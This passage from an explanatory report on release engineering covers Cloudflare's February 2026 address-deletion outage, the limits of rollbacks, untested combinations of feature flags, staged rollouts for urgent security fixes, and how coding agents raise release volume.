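The reform work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for those addresses. Staff used to remove these addresses by hand when customers asked. To make this safer, engineers wrote an automatic job to query a database for address blocks awaiting deletion and then delete them.

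The job's request named the filter `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The database server treated the blank as if there were no filter and returned every block, and the job began deleting them all. Any value would have prevented this, so the repair could have been as short as:

```
-/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
+/v1/prefixes?pending_delete=true
```

Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow but not the job running by itself, and their staging data wasn't realistic enough to reveal the problem.

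The job removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have removed the rest in less than two and a half hours. Tuber and Trumic credit this gradual pace with sparing the other customers. But the pace only gave people time to react, and no automatic check stopped the deletions.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure, as it had in December. The safer defaults might not have helped either, because the request looked valid and the server returned readable data. Cloudflare's spring announcement claimed only that the finished work would have prevented the two 2025 outages.

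Evidence since then is encouraging but weak. Cloudflare's list of posts about outages includes seven disruptions to its services between June 2025 and February 2026, and none between then and 25 October 2026. But the list is incomplete, since it omits the January release of the DNS resolver and a major disruption on 22 June 2026, which Pingoru's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) links to a cut fibre cable. Staged releases can't prevent a cut cable, so the June disruption is little evidence for or against the reforms.

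Smaller incidents remain common. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) counts 78 to 101 a month from April to October 2026, with the most in October. The latest are mostly minor and limited to one region or product. Pingoru began counting in April, so its figures can't show whether incidents became less common after the reforms. The notices also rarely give a cause.

A better measure would compare the number of faulty changes Snapstone has stopped with the number it has missed, but Cloudflare's announcement gives neither. Gergely calls gradual configuration releases "invisible labor", because the only sign that they work is that outages don't happen. They also slow every release, so he thinks they make little sense for small companies that value speed over stability.

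### What a rollback cannot quickly undo

A rollback works best within minutes of a release, when engineers know what changed and little else depends on it. By November 2026, Microsoft's July update was far too old for a quick rollback. Charles Lamanna, quoted by Constantin, said feature flags and staged releases couldn't reverse it quickly either, and Microsoft's automatic recovery system wasn't designed for such a broad failure. Some of the company's planned improvements will continue into 2027, according to 365Fanatic.

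Restoring deleted data can take much longer than stopping the faulty code. In Cloudflare's February outage, an engineer stopped the cleanup job at 18:46 UTC, but the last customers didn't recover until 23:03, more than four hours later. Many could restore their own service by announcing their addresses again from Cloudflare's website. About 300 address blocks had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings back to every server. Cloudflare reported a total duration of 6 hours and 7 minutes, although its timeline shows an hour less.

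Tuber and Trumic describe two remedies. Cloudflare would save snapshots of its address data and release them in stages, so that engineers could return to an earlier snapshot almost at once. It would also add a circuit breaker, which stops a process that deletes too much too quickly. With a limit of 50 blocks in 10 minutes, the February job would have stopped in less than 3 minutes. The limit would also stop some legitimate mass deletions until a person approved them.

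A database that mixes good and bad records can be harder to repair than one with missing data. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* describes a November 2026 outage at Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software. Services at the company's backup site unexpectedly wrote to its main databases and left them inconsistent. Restoring an old copy of a database in that situation can also erase valid changes customers made after the copy was saved, so engineers may have to separate the good records from the bad ones.

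### Untested combinations of flags

Every feature flag doubles the number of settings a program can have. Ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million, so a team can't test them all. Cloudflare's killswitch on an "execute" rule was one such untested combination.

Testing every pair of flags takes far fewer tests than testing every combination of all the flags. With 20 flags, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four on/off combinations for every pair. These tests can miss faults that need three particular settings at once, and they cover only the flags and features someone thought to include. Removing a flag once everyone uses the new code halves the number of combinations, but it also removes the quickest way to turn that code off.

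### Urgent security fixes

A slow release leaves most users exposed to a security flaw for longer. Suppose releasing a fix everywhere at once has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage, an expected loss of $200,000, and a staged release would cut that loss to $20,000. Suppose also that attackers have a 1% chance each day of causing $50 million in damage while the flaw remains open. Each day of delay then costs $500,000 on average, so the staged release is worthwhile only if it delays the fix by less than about 9 hours.

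The break-even point depends heavily on guesses about attackers. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.1%, the company can wait more than three days. Even in the urgent case, it has time for a canary of an hour or two, which would catch any fault that affects a large share of requests. Surfing Complexity notes that the slowdown of the National Security Agency's classified network was the only outage that week that news reports explicitly tied to a security patch.

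### When agents increase the number of releases

Coding agents can increase the number of changes much faster than a company can increase its traffic. If each release needs a 50-minute canary and only one can run at a time, a company can make at most 28 releases a day. To make more, it has to shorten the canaries, combine changes or run several releases at once.

Shortening the canary to 10 minutes would reduce the chance of seeing the one-in-100,000 defect from 95% to 45%. Releasing several changes together allows a longer canary but makes each release riskier. If 1% of changes are faulty, a release with ten independent changes has almost a 10% chance of containing a fault, and rolling it back would usually remove nine good changes along with the bad one.

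Cloudflare already runs releases at the same time routinely. It started more than 50 releases of its Workers system in one seven-day period, and a release often began before the previous one had finished. Overlap makes it harder to tell which version caused an increase in errors. Testing also takes longer when versions split traffic, since five new versions sharing the same 1% would each need more than four hours to receive 300,000 requests.

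The checks also have to improve as releases become more frequent. If a company triples its releases at the same failure rate, a staged rollout that used to stop 80% of faulty releases has to stop 93% to let through no more than before. False alarms also become more frequent. A health check that wrongly stops 2% of good releases does so about once every five days at 10 releases a day, but twice a day at 100. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start overriding the health check.

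Frequent releases also make old defects harder to remove. At 50 releases a week, a defect that stays dormant for two weeks, as Google's did, is followed by about 100 newer releases before it causes an outage. Rolling back to the version before the defect would undo all of them, including any security fixes. A flag around the individual change lets engineers turn off only that change, as long as nobody has deleted the flag or the old code.
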